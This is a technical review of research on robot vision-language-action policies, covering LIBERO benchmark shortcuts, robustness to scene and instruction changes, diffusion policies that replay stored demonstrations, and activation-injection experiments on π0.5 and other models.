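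They propose training on the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so this method picks out the rare, informative mazes where the cheese is elsewhere and repeats them. In this game, the method needed only 1% of the training mazes to be of this kind, while domain randomisation needed about 10%.

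The difficulty is knowing the best possible reward. When the researchers supplied the exact value, their most flexible method worked in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was informative. But it did worse than plain randomisation in the game with keys and chests when it had to estimate the value from the agent's own best attempts. The method also requires a correct reward on the unusual levels and some way to generate those levels.

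Regret wouldn't expose a simulator error like wall sliding, because the best possible reward in a faulty simulator includes any reward gained by exploiting the fault. Correcting such an error takes information from outside the simulator. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) provides some by continuing to train a VLA on real demonstrations while the VLA practises in a simulator that the researchers don't assume is accurate.

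## How much of a high benchmark score survives a changed scene or instruction?

An agent that has learned to slide along virtual walls scores well only while the simulator allows sliding. A policy trained on the LIBERO benchmark can also score well by relying on conditions that never vary, because the test barely differs from the training demonstrations. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test task has the same instruction, background, objects and goal as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice.

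In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 90 million parameters, less than a thirtieth of π0's size, to see how little a policy needs to score well on LIBERO. The network takes no language input and receives the task's number in a list instead of an instruction. It scored 99.0% on LIBERO-Spatial, 100% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long, close to the best published results on the first three. Even on LIBERO-Goal, then, a policy only has to tell ten fixed instructions apart. Larger policies may still have broader skill, but researchers have to change the test to find out, since a policy can score well on this one with or without that skill.

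### Which changes to the scene hurt most?

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including three versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate successor to OpenVLA. It changed one aspect of the test at a time, in seven categories. The table shows how many percentage points success rates fell, with averages calculated from the paper's results for each model. Without changes, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of rollouts and π0 in 94.2%.

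| What changed | Average loss, ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 62 | 37.4 | 78.4 |
| Arm's starting pose | 60 | 59.9 | 87.6 |
| Image noise and blur | 40 | 20.4 | 14.8 |
| Extra objects, or target moved | 30 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Lighting | 30 | 11.3 | 14.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 15.6 | 33.2 |
| Background textures | 23 | 4.7 | 15.7 |

Some changes moved the camera up to twice its original distance from the scene. They hurt performance less when the robot also had a wrist camera, which moves with the hand and keeps its usual view of the gripper. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera lost 78.5 points, about twice as much as the version with it. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts, but success fell almost to zero when both cameras were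 blacked out.

The figures for objects combine two different results. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene made little difference to five of the models, but moving the target hurt performance much more. Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness by shifting the target step by step. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the target was more than 0.2 simulator length units from its usual place, and π0.5 stopped at about 0.4. The arm usually went to the old position.

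LIBERO-PRO also changes the objects' appearance, the wording, the surroundings and the task itself. Its headline result, a fall from over 90% to 0%, comes from moving objects and changing tasks. The effects of the other changes varied by model and suite. The position test is especially informative on LIBERO-Goal, where the objects normally stay in the same places. According to *APT* (2026), this test swaps the objects' starting positions but keeps the instruction the same. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded in 38% of rollouts, compared with about 98% when everything is in its usual place. π0.5 therefore relies on more than remembered positions.

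Real rooms differ from training in several ways at once, so Fei and colleagues also applied changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one of them, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is negative whenever

$$s_{11}<\frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}} .$$

Two changes together consistently reduced success more than their separate effects would predict. For example, if success is 90% normally and 60% under either change alone, each change cuts success by a third, so the predicted success rate under both is 40%.

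*Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released LIBERO-Plus code inserts details of each change into the instruction, even in the six categories that should leave the wording alone. Part of the drop in scores in those categories could therefore come from the odd wording.

### New combinations and accumulating changes

*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduces LIBERO-Gen, which tests policies separately on familiar conditions, new combinations of familiar elements, and new domains. The best model, π0.5, succeeded 64.0% of the time on new spatial combinations but only 21.2% of the time on new task combinations.

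*LIBERO-X*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, introduces a benchmark with five levels, each keeping the previous level's changes and adding another. They also collected new training data by remote control, with an average of six tasks per scene, so that a scene no longer identifies its task. They trained five models on these data: OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0.5, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5.

| Level | What it adds | Average success | π0.5 |
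|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small shifts in position | 39.4% | 65.2% |
| 2 | larger shifts | 29.6% | 53.2% |
| 3 | rearranged scenes, such as the target and another object trading places | 17.0% | 36.0% |
| 4 | new colours, textures and sizes, lookalikes and unfamiliar objects | 11.5% | 24.1% |
| 5 | reworded instructions | 8.2% | 18.0% |

Rearranging the scene lowered success the most. Rewording the instruction, the last step, removed more than a quarter of the remaining success, though the drop looks small because the success rate was already low. At level 4, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of rollouts with lookalike objects and 7.2% with unfamiliar ones.

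The low scores at level 1 need a different explanation, since the scenes there closely resemble training. The dataset has 2,520 demonstrations for 600 tasks, or about four per task, compared with 50 per task in the original LIBERO. The benchmark therefore partly measures how well a policy learns from very few examples. The robot also has to finish within 1.1 times the average human time.

Wang and colleagues argue that variety in training data matters more than quantity. OpenVLA-OFT reached 29.0% at level 1 after training on their data, but only 0.9% after training on more than 20,000 demonstrations from LIBERO-Plus, which repeat the original LIBERO movements in altered scenes. The gap may not be due to variety alone, because the LIBERO-Plus version had also not been trained on the LIBERO-X tasks.

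### Have newer models become more robust?

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen since its release, even for models that never trained on its changes. OpenVLA originally averaged 15.6%, π0 53.6% and OpenVLA-OFT 69.6%. Among models from 2026, *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports 72.7%, and *RoboSeed* (2026) gives 80.0% for ABot-M0, which keeps most of its 96.8% success rate on ordinary LIBERO. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 85.1% for a policy that receives a demonstration as part of its input. Compared with a comparable model, it gained most when the camera moved, at 23.5 points, but only 0.1 point when the objects moved, because the demonstration then showed the wrong spatial arrangement.

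The remaining weaknesses differ between models. PLaW-VLA succeeds in 73.5% of tests with a changed starting pose, compared with 6.0% for π0, but in only 41.5% of tests with a changed camera. Averages can also hide how quickly success falls as the changes get harder. The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) averages 69.2%, but its success rate falls from 80.4% at the easiest of five difficulty levels to 53.3% at the hardest.

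*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test with less encouraging results. It applied 22 kinds of interference, including sensor and motor faults as well as scene changes, to seven models at three strengths. GR00T N1.7's success rate fell from 95.0% to an average of 57.4%, and π0.5's fell from 97.0% to 62.7%. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most damage, reducing the models' success to about a third of its normal level, while adding an object to the table reduced it to 78% of normal.

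Some of these losses aren't evidence that a policy misunderstands the task. Under the strongest motion blur, π0.5 kept only 0.5% of its normal success, but a robot that can't see the bowl clearly lacks information it needs. A moved camera or an extra object leaves enough information to do the task, so failure under those changes is better evidence of what the policy has learned.

### Removing the instruction

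In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a LIBERO score depends on the instruction. They took normally trained policies and removed the instruction only during the test, whereas Lian and colleagues had hidden it throughout training.

| Success without instruction | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal | Average | Average with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
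| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% | 69.1% | 97.1% |
| π0.5 | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% | 51.7% | 96.9% |
| π0 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% | 18.5% | 94.2% |

The results for LIBERO-Goal follow from its design, with ten goals in a single scene. Without an instruction, nothing distinguishes a test of one goal from a test of another, so the policy has the same chance $p_g$ of completing goal $g$ whichever goal the tester has in mind. If each rollout completes at most one goal, these chances add up to no more than 1, and the average success rate is

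$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{g=1}^{10}p_g\le\frac{1}{10}.$$

OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 are at this limit, so they still complete one of the ten goals nearly every time.

The problem also occurs outside LIBERO. In RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, Lian and colleagues found that a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of rollouts, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

Zhou and colleagues make the broader claim that a policy's output doesn't change even when the instruction is nonsense. In their example, they replaced an instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with random letters, and the robot still picked up the salad dressing. The example is plausible because it comes from LIBERO-Object, where the surrounding objects reveal the target. OpenVLA-OFT scores almost the same on that suite with and without instructions. But the claim can't hold for LIBERO-Goal,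 and it doesn't describe π0, whose LIBERO-Object score falls from 98.8% to 26.8% without the instruction. Zhou and colleagues themselves report that small changes in wording can badly disrupt the models.

Fei and colleagues also tested blank instructions and reported that OpenVLA-OFT got significantly worse only on LIBERO-Long. That result is hard to reconcile with the 10% limit on LIBERO-Goal, which Fang and colleagues' results closely match.

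Text can also disrupt a policy that doesn't need it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT kept about two thirds of its normal success under several changes of wording, but only 0.4% when the instruction contained competing content. AVA-VLA failed in the same way, while the other five models kept at least 60% of their normal success under the mildest version. A drop in success after a change of wording is therefore weak evidence that a policy had been using the words to choose its target. A better test is to request a different task and see which task the robot performs.

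### Asking for a different task

Fang and colleagues built such a test, called LIBERO-CF. It gives counterfactual instructions, which name different but feasible tasks in scenes the policy was trained on. Its 50 tasks include picking up objects that were part of the background in training, longer tasks with new targets, and tasks with objects absent from the LIBERO training data. They ran each task 50 times and recorded whether the robot completed the requested task or the one it was trained to do in that scene.

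| Policy | Completed the requested task | Completed the old training task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 13.8% | 39.3% |

A robot that completes the old task after the instruction changes has seen the scene clearly and controlled its arm well, but has chosen the wrong task. The robots went to the requested object more often than they completed the requested task. For example, π0.5 touched the object in 30.8% of rollouts, but sometimes failed to finish the task after choosing correctly.

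For π0, a wrong instruction sometimes preserved the old behaviour better than no instruction. In LIBERO-Object scenes, it completed the old task in 45.0% of rollouts when the instruction named another object, but in only 26.8% when there was no instruction. It seems to need some instruction to work normally, even when the object named has little effect on what it does.

Fang and colleagues tested whether the old target was drawing the robot away by removing that target from the scenes that tested spatial instructions, while keeping the instructions the same. Average success for three policies doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%. It rose from 24.4% to 54.4% for π0.5 and from 1.1% to 14.4% for OpenVLA-OFT.

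These policies could therefore do more of the requested tasks than their first scores suggested. But removing an object also makes the scene less crowded, which may account for some of the gain. Removing an unrelated object instead would show how much. The robots still failed in 60% of rollouts without the old target, so its presence can't explain every failure.

### Two ways to strengthen the instruction

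Fang and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance, changes how the robot uses a policy without retraining it. At each decision, the robot computes one action chunk with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and another from the images alone, $a_{\text{uncond}}$. The difference between them estimates the instruction's influence, and the method amplifies it:

$$a_{\text{CAG}}=a_{\text{uncond}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{cond}}-a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

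With $\omega=1$, the result is the ordinary policy's action. Suppose the policy would move the gripper 4 cm to the right, towards the old target, when given only the images, and 1 cm to the right when also given the instruction. With $\omega=1.5$, the gripper moves half a centimetre to the left, towards the object that the person requested ($4+1.5\times(1-4)=-0.5$). With $\omega=3$, it would move 5 cm to the left, possibly past the object. Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance made movements less accurate. They used $\omega=1.5$ for π0 and π0.5, and $\omega=3$ for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied more on the images.

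The simplest version gets $a_{\text{uncond}}$ by running the same policy without the instruction. This raised π0.5's success on the requested tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%. Using a separate network trained only on images and actions instead raised success to 21.7% and reduced completion of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%, so the method stopped the wrong task more often than it produced the right one. The difference was larger for OpenVLA-OFT, where completion of the old task fell by 37.6 points and success on the requested one rose by 1.7.

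On a real arm, the version with the separate network raised π0.5's success by an average of 17.2%. It needs about twice the memory and raises the time per action chunk from 80 to about 133 milliseconds. Fang and colleagues note that guidance can't supply a missing skill. Guidance also does nothing if the policy ignores the instruction, because it works by multiplying the difference the instruction makes.

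The other remedy is task scrubbing, the training change from Gerigk and colleagues that stopped π0 from following the camera viewpoint. Its total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{action}}+w\,L_{\text{task}},$$

where $L_{\text{action}}$ is the usual loss for predicting actions, $L_{\text{task}}$ is the second network's error in guessing the task from the image features, and $w$ sets the strength of the method. The second network learns to reduce this error, but the method reverses the sign of the gradient before it reaches the part of the policy that produces the image features, so that part learns to increase the error. The image features keep shifting in response, which makes them an unreliable guide to the task. The instruction remains a stable guide, so the policy learns to use it.

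Besides the viewpoint test, Gerigk and colleagues tried two other visual cues. During training in the RoboTwin simulator, the background colour indicated whether to put a block on the left or the right. With the colours swapped, scrubbing raised π0's success from 0% to 62% and π0.5's from 0% to 39%. But it also lowered π0.5's success with the original colours from 97% to 57%.

The method worked better in the real-robot test with the coloured cups and the blue towel. One SmolVLA variant had always followed the visual cues before scrubbing, but afterwards it followed the instruction in all 40 swapped rollouts. The ordinary SmolVLA improved from 47.5% to 92.5%. These results come from one training run per model.

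Gerigk and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, penalising the policy for attending to the image. With this penalty, the instruction accounted for over 90% of the combined influence they measured inside the network, but π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of swapped rollouts. Reducing attention to images was evidently not enough to make the instruction determine the action.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) takes a third approach, aimed at visual changes in general. Its policy lost an average of 12.5 points under four kinds of visual change from LIBERO-Plus, compared with 37.6 for OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera. Its policy also scored lower on ordinary LIBERO, so anyone choosing between the two by that score would have picked the less robust one.

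### Narrow training or a shortcut?

Jiang, Tan and colleagues object that LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus test policies on changes outside the benchmark's training data, so a lower score may only show weak generalisation. For instance, LIBERO's demonstrations never vary the camera position, so a policy can fail when the camera moves simply because its training data didn't show how the same movement looks from another position.

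The evidence mostly suggests that a policy can fail from a new camera viewpoint even when it has learned the skills the task requires. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* describes a correction to a policy's image features that has only about 4,000 adjustable parameters and needs a single round of adaptation. The correction raised the success rate at new viewpoints from 48.5% to 87.1%. Such a small change is unlikely to have taught the policy how to grasp and place objects, so the policy probably had most of that skill already.

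Fei and colleagues got a similar result by training OpenVLA-OFT on altered versions of LIBERO. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses. The average over all seven categories rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Starting poses may have improved less because the altered data reuse the original arm movements, so they show how a task looks from new angles but not how to begin it from a new pose.

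Narrow training is a weaker explanation for a drop in score when the new test stays within the range of the training data. In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, a robot follows five instructions in a row at a table with coloured blocks. The blocks start in many positions during training, but the official test always uses the same starting positions. When Jiang, Tan and colleagues drew new ones from the training range, the average number of tasks X-VLA completed fell from 4.17 to 3.14. They found no such effect on LIBERO, where drawing new starting positions in the usual way changed the success of three policies by less than one point. Those policies had not memorised the exact test positions, but this result doesn't show how they would handle larger shifts.

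The kind of error also helps to distinguish reliance on the scene from lack of practice. A policy with too little practice at a new task might hesitate, miss the object or drop it. In LIBERO-CF, π0.5 instead completed the old task in most rollouts. Even when the instruction named an object that it had never seen in LIBERO's training data, it completed the old task 69.6% of the time. Reliance on the scene explains why the robot carried out another task so competently, whereas lack of practice can explain only why it failed to pick up the unfamiliar object.

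Still, the scene predicts the task so well because training is narrow, and a little variety can weaken the link. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of a main task in each scene and zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task. They then requested four of the alternatives, ten times each.

| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
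|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two examples are too few to teach a robot to grasp from scratch, so they probably helped the policy connect the instruction to movements it could mostly make already, although they also gave it practice at the new tasks.

Failures on moved objects are harder to interpret. A shift of 0.2 units goes well beyond LIBERO's usual variation, so narrow training should cause some loss. But when Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the arm still went to the dressing's usual place and closed the gripper on nothing. That looks more like a movement that no longer depended on seeing the object than a failure to recognise it in a new position.

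## Do robot policies replay stored movements?

A gripper that closes on nothing at the salad dressing's usual place seems to be replaying a recorded movement. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that some policies work much like this even when they succeed. They hypothesize that a diffusion policy trained on a small dataset acts as a lookup table. At each decision, it finds the training image most similar to the current one and reproduces the movement that followed it in the demonstration.

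Diffusion policies typically have over 100 million parameters and learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations. Engineers usually train them until they fit those demonstrations almost exactly, even though their error on held-out demonstrations is high by then. In most of machine learning, that pattern means a network has memorised its examples and will do badly on new ones. Yet these policies do well on real robots, and He and colleagues think memorisation is the reason.

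### The cup test

To test the hypothesis, He and colleagues trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup. They recorded one demonstration for each of 30 evenly spaced cup positions, leaving a square in the middle of the workspace empty. One camera watched from a fixed position and another sat on the robot's wrist. They then gave the policy four kinds of new input:

- The cup stood between training positions.
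- The cup moved slowly across the empty square.
- The cup moved gradually out of the fixed camera's view.
- The cup stood at a training position, but with distractions such as a hammer on the table, different lighting, or a picture of a cat or a dog in place of the fixed camera's image.

A policy that adapts its movements should reach between two demonstrated paths when the cup stands between two training positions. To measure whether it did, they defined a similarity score,

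$$S=1-\frac{d(\tau,\tau_1)}{d(\tau_1,\tau_2)},$$

where $\tau$ is the new path, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the closest and second-closest training paths, and $d$ is the average distance between matched points on two paths. Suppose the two training paths are 4 cm apart on average. A new path halfway between them is 2 cm from the closest, so it scores 0.5. A path only 0.2 cm from the closest scores 0.95, and an exact replay scores 1.

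The policy's scores stayed close to 1. When the cup was between training positions, the robot followed one of the neighbouring demonstrations almost exactly. Even when shown the pictures of a cat or a dog, it made a movement from the training set. Across the distraction tests, nearly all the close matches were to the same one or two demonstrations, which He and colleagues interpret as the policy's default.

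The score measures only copying, so a perfect copy of the wrong movement also scores 1. The animal pictures were a milder test than they sound, because the wrist camera kept working and the cup stayed at a training position. In five of seven out-of-distribution scenes, the policy reproduced the correct movement for that position. If the cup stood in the same place throughout these tests, a policy that ignored the distractions would also have repeated a single movement. The results with the cup between training positions are better evidence for the hypothesis, because a policy that adapts should move differently there from one that copies.

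### An explicit lookup table

If a diffusion policy works like a lookup table, an actual lookup table should perform as well. He and colleagues built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). A small network converts each training frame (both camera images and, in some versions, the gripper's position) into a short list of numbers. It learns to produce similar lists for two altered copies of the same frame and dissimilar lists for different frames. The table stores each list with its place in the demonstrations. At run time, ALT converts the current frame the same way, finds the most similar stored list and plays the movement that followed the matching frame. If even the best match is poor, ALT flags the situation as unfamiliar, and the robot can switch to a safe fallback.

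When the cup was at the training positions, ALT and the diffusion policy both completed every grasp on the real robot. ALT took about 0.009 seconds per decision, compared with 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy, and used less than 1% as much memory. A cruder table that compared raw pixels also found the right demonstration every time, but it completed only 63.3% of the grasps.

ALT's success shows that a lookup table is enough for this task when the cup is exactly where it was in a demonstration. The diffusion policy may still work differently, since any competent policy should agree with the demonstrations at those positions.

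### Why a diffusion policy tends to copy

There is also a mathematical reason to expect copying. A diffusion policy learns to remove noise from demonstrated actions, and for a finite set of demonstrations, the best possible way to do this has an exact formula. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, use the formula to control a robot without training a network. Leaving out some scaling and smoothing, the estimate of the clean action is

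$$\hat a=\sum_i w_i\,a_i,\qquad w_i\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-a_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

Here $a_i$ and $z_i$ are the stored actions and observations, $x$ is the noisy action, $z$ is the current observation, and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise left. The setting $h$ controls how similar a stored observation must be to $z$ to count. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1.

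Suppose two demonstrations match the current observation equally well, with actions 0 and 4, and the noisy action is 1. With a lot of noise left ($\sigma=2$), the weights are about 73% and 27%, and the estimate is 1.1. With little noise left ($\sigma=0.5$), action 0 has almost all the weight, and the estimate is about 0. As the noise shrinks, the process settles on a stored action. A network that learned this formula perfectly could produce only actions from its training set. Real diffusion networks produce new outputs because they fit the formula imperfectly, and tend to smooth over the gaps between examples.

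Mishra and Manchester add such smoothing deliberately. Their policy copies one demonstration when it is much closer than the rest and blends several when they are about equally close. On simulated tasks, they compared it with a policy that copies the nearest stored action and with published results for trained diffusion policies. All the policies received the objects' positions directly, without camera images.

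| Task | Nearest stored action | Blend of nearby stored actions | Trained diffusion policies (two designs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 2% | 29% | 96–100% |
| Square | 14% | 80% | 89–93% |
| Transport | 1% | 59% | 82–84% |
| Tool hang | 7% | 20% | 30–87% |

The trained policies must therefore do more than copy the example that is nearest by a simple measure. They may have learned a better measure of which situations are alike, as ALT does, or they may blend movements. Blending accounts for much of the gap on Square and Transport but little of it on Can. Mishra and Manchester suggest this may be because the can's starting position varies much more.

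How much a policy copies also depends on how long it trains. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of the same simulated threading task, then gave both the same unfamiliar observations and starting noise. As training continued, the policies' actions first became more alike, then drifted apart as each policy moved closer to its own training set. The policies had no demonstrations in common, so their growing agreement must have come from regularities in the task, which means they generalised before they memorised.

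This finding weakens the claim that a diffusion policy has to overfit to work. A study by He and colleagues had found that a policy still couldn't reproduce its training movements accurately when its error on held-out data was lowest. But they measured its error in removing noise, which often predicts a robot's performance poorly. Sun and colleagues instead used errors in the actions to choose when to stop training. On a real robot that pushed a T-shaped block, the policy they chose, from pass 46 of 200 through the data, beat the final one by 10% in single attempts.

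He and colleagues expect that with more data, diffusion policies could learn to do more than replay stored movements, although in 2025 they thought this was beyond the state of the art. In a toy experiment, a large network trained on a small sample of points from a star-shaped outline reproduced only those points, except that it sometimes filled in short stretches where they lay close together. With 100,000 points, it learned the whole outline.

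Factors other than task data also matter. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, a later version of the work, compares three policies trained on the same task data. The diffusion policy memorised. ACT, a smaller network that predicts action chunks without diffusion, interpolated between demonstrations but handled unfamiliar inputs badly. GR00T, which had substantial pretraining, interpolated and also handled unfamiliar inputs well. The lookup hypothesis therefore doesn't necessarily extend from small diffusion policies to pretrained VLAs.

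### Can a lookup be a skill?

A lookup table can meet the earlier standard for having learned a task. If it selects stored movements by the cup's position, it will reach for the cup correctly whatever stands beside it. If it selects them by the bowl's position, it is using a shortcut. Both tables replay stored movements, so evidence of replay doesn't show which cue the policy uses. The cup test can't show this either, because its score compares only the movements.

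A lookup table needs many demonstrations. Suppose a gripper can grasp a cup despite being up to 2 cm off. A table that only replays whole movements needs a demonstration within 2 cm of every possible cup position. On a square grid, the demonstrations can be at most 2.8 cm apart, so a counter 50 cm on each side requires about 320. If the robot must also put the cup on a saucer that could be anywhere on the same counter, the number rises to about 100,000. A policy that can work out a movement for a position between two demonstrations needs far fewer.

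A robot that takes new camera images after each action chunk can partly overcome this limit. It might reach towards the cup with one stored movement, then use the wrist camera's closer view to select a better one. But combining movements may lead to a situation that no single demonstration contains. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026), which builds policies directly from stored demonstrations, treats this mismatch as the central difficulty. Its method adjusts the retrieved movement to compensate.

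### Injecting one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues used activation injection to look for stored movements inside VLAs. First, they recorded a policy's activations while it successfully performed one task, the source. Then they started a different task, the destination, in its own scene. At each time step $t$, they replaced the activations $H$ in the chosen layers with those recorded at the same step of the source run:

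$$H_t^{\text{destination}}\leftarrow H_t^{\text{source}}.$$

Grant and colleagues overwrote the activations in layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's action expert at all 50 positions in the action chunk. They reasoned that if these activations encode a general idea of the task, such as picking up a bowl, the policy should apply it to the objects now in view, but if they encode a path to a particular place, the arm should retrace that path whatever the new scene contains. The arm retraced the path, and they call this kind of encoding a coordinate-bound motor program.

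Their main measure, the override rate, compares each action $a_t$ in the injected run with the actions at the same step of the source and destination runs:

$$\Delta_t=\cos\!\big(a_t,\,a_t^{\text{source}}\big)-\cos\!\big(a_t,\,a_t^{\text{destination}}\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two actions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A step counts for the source if $\Delta_t$ is above 0.05, for the destination if it is below −0.05, and as a tie otherwise. The override rate is the source's share of the steps that are not ties. A second version of the rate includes every step and counts how often $\Delta_t$ is above zero.

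| Model | Injected runs | Completed the destination task | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% (52.8% by gripper velocity) |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% (by gripper velocity) |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The treatment of ties matters most for X-VLA, whose 99.8% excludes the 60% of steps that were ties. A tie doesn't show whether the policy replayed a movement or resisted, since two tasks may call for the same motion at that moment, such as lowering the arm. The figure for GR00T N1.5 depends heavily on whether the researchers compare the policy's actions or the gripper's velocity, so it supports no firm conclusion.

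In GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA, injection ruined the destination task every time but produced the source movement only about half the time, so much of its effect was disruption. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower rate to the way its action expert and vision-language model exchange information, but the method could also explain it. In the other VLAs, they replaced a layer's whole output. SmolVLA's code allowed them to replace only one part of it, so information about the current scene could still pass through. SmolVLA's average also combines a 78.6% override rate from injecting into the action expert with a 25.6% rate from injecting into the vision-language model.

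### What the controls rule out

Grant and colleagues tested whether a large disturbance alone could push a policy into the nearest stored movement. They injected random activations, the same size as the recorded ones, into the same layers of π0.5. Only 22% of 50 runs resembled the source task, 42% resembled the destination task, and the rest resembled neither, so the content of the recorded activations matters.

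They also played the recorded activations back in shuffled order. This reduced the override rate only from 100% to 87.0%, though it should have fallen sharply if it measured faithful replay. The rate seems to depend largely on the general direction in which a task moves the arm. Comparing the shapes of whole paths is a stricter check. In LIBERO-Goal, the injected path was closer to the source path in 90.7% of runs. On long tasks, the share was only 45.8%, although Grant and colleagues think this comparison was distorted because injected runs ended early.

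Weaker injections still had an effect. When the researchers mixed equal parts of recorded and live activations, 34 of 35 runs followed the source. When only a quarter of the mixture was recorded, 4 runs did, but success on the destination task still fell from 34 runs to 19. Feedback may explain why an equal mixture favoured the source so strongly. Once the recorded activations pull the arm off course, the live ones come from a situation unfamiliar to the policy, while the recorded ones keep steering the arm the same way.

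Finally, they trained π0.5 on 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations and repeated the injection. All 54 runs followed the source each time. They conclude that the number of demonstrations doesn't affect the override, but the experiment's design could explain the result just as well.

### How much follows from the method

Layers 16 and 17 are the last two in π0.5's action expert, followed only by a final conversion of activations into an action. Once recorded activations fill all 50 positions in these layers, the current camera images can no longer affect the movement. The policy would retrace the source path even if its earlier layers had correctly located every object in the new scene.

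The arithmetic of flow matching confirms this. The earlier example started from a noise value of −2 and followed directions that added up to 6, arriving at the action 4. An injected run follows the same recorded directions from its own noise. If that noise is −2 again, the action is 4 again. If it is 1, the action is 7. In general,

$$a_{\text{injected}}=a_{\text{source}}+(\text{new noise}-\text{source noise}).$$

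Grant and colleagues derive this equation and report that the actions match exactly when they reuse the source's noise. In simulation they drew fresh noise, which shifted the actions considerably. The actions evidently kept their general direction, since the override rate stayed near 100%. The 99.6% result for π0.5 was therefore close to guaranteed.

Suppose an engineer runs the same experiment on a classical controller, recording the motor commands it sends as it reaches for a cup on Monday and substituting them for its commands on Tuesday, when the cup is somewhere else. The arm goes to where the cup stood on Monday. This doesn't show that the controller can't detect the cup, because the engineer replaced the commands after the controller had computed where to go.

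The results for the other VLAs don't all follow so directly from the method. For OpenVLA-OFT, Grant and colleagues injected at several depths, starting with the first layer. But if an injection replaces everything in a layer, including its information about the images, later layers receive information only about the source scene. Even a competent policy would then produce the source movement.

### The real arm

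Grant and colleagues repeated the test on a physical arm, a UR10e, after training π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Without injection, the policy succeeded in 76.2% of attempts. They recorded its activations as it put a plush toy in a bowl and as it stacked a grey block on a blue one, then injected each recording while it attempted the other task. This time they reused the noise from the recorded run.

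| Rollouts that followed the source task | Source: stacking blocks | Source: toy in bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random activations of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the second column's eight exceptions, the arm also began by reaching for the toy but went off course after failing to grasp it.

The researchers then moved the source object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the injected arm still went to the recorded position, where it closed on empty air, or on another object if one was there. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but with the colours wrong.

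Without injection, the same policy reached for the object in its new position. This is better evidence about the policy than the 50 injected trials. A policy that could only replay a fixed path would have gone to the old position, so this one must have used its cameras to adjust the movement, at least over this distance. Grant and colleagues accept that the fixed coordinates belong to the injected program. But they also write that fine-tuned VLAs learn programs tied to specific coordinates, and that the scene determines which one runs. They offer this as an explanation for failures on benchmarks with moved objects. The injection results don't establish that broader claim.

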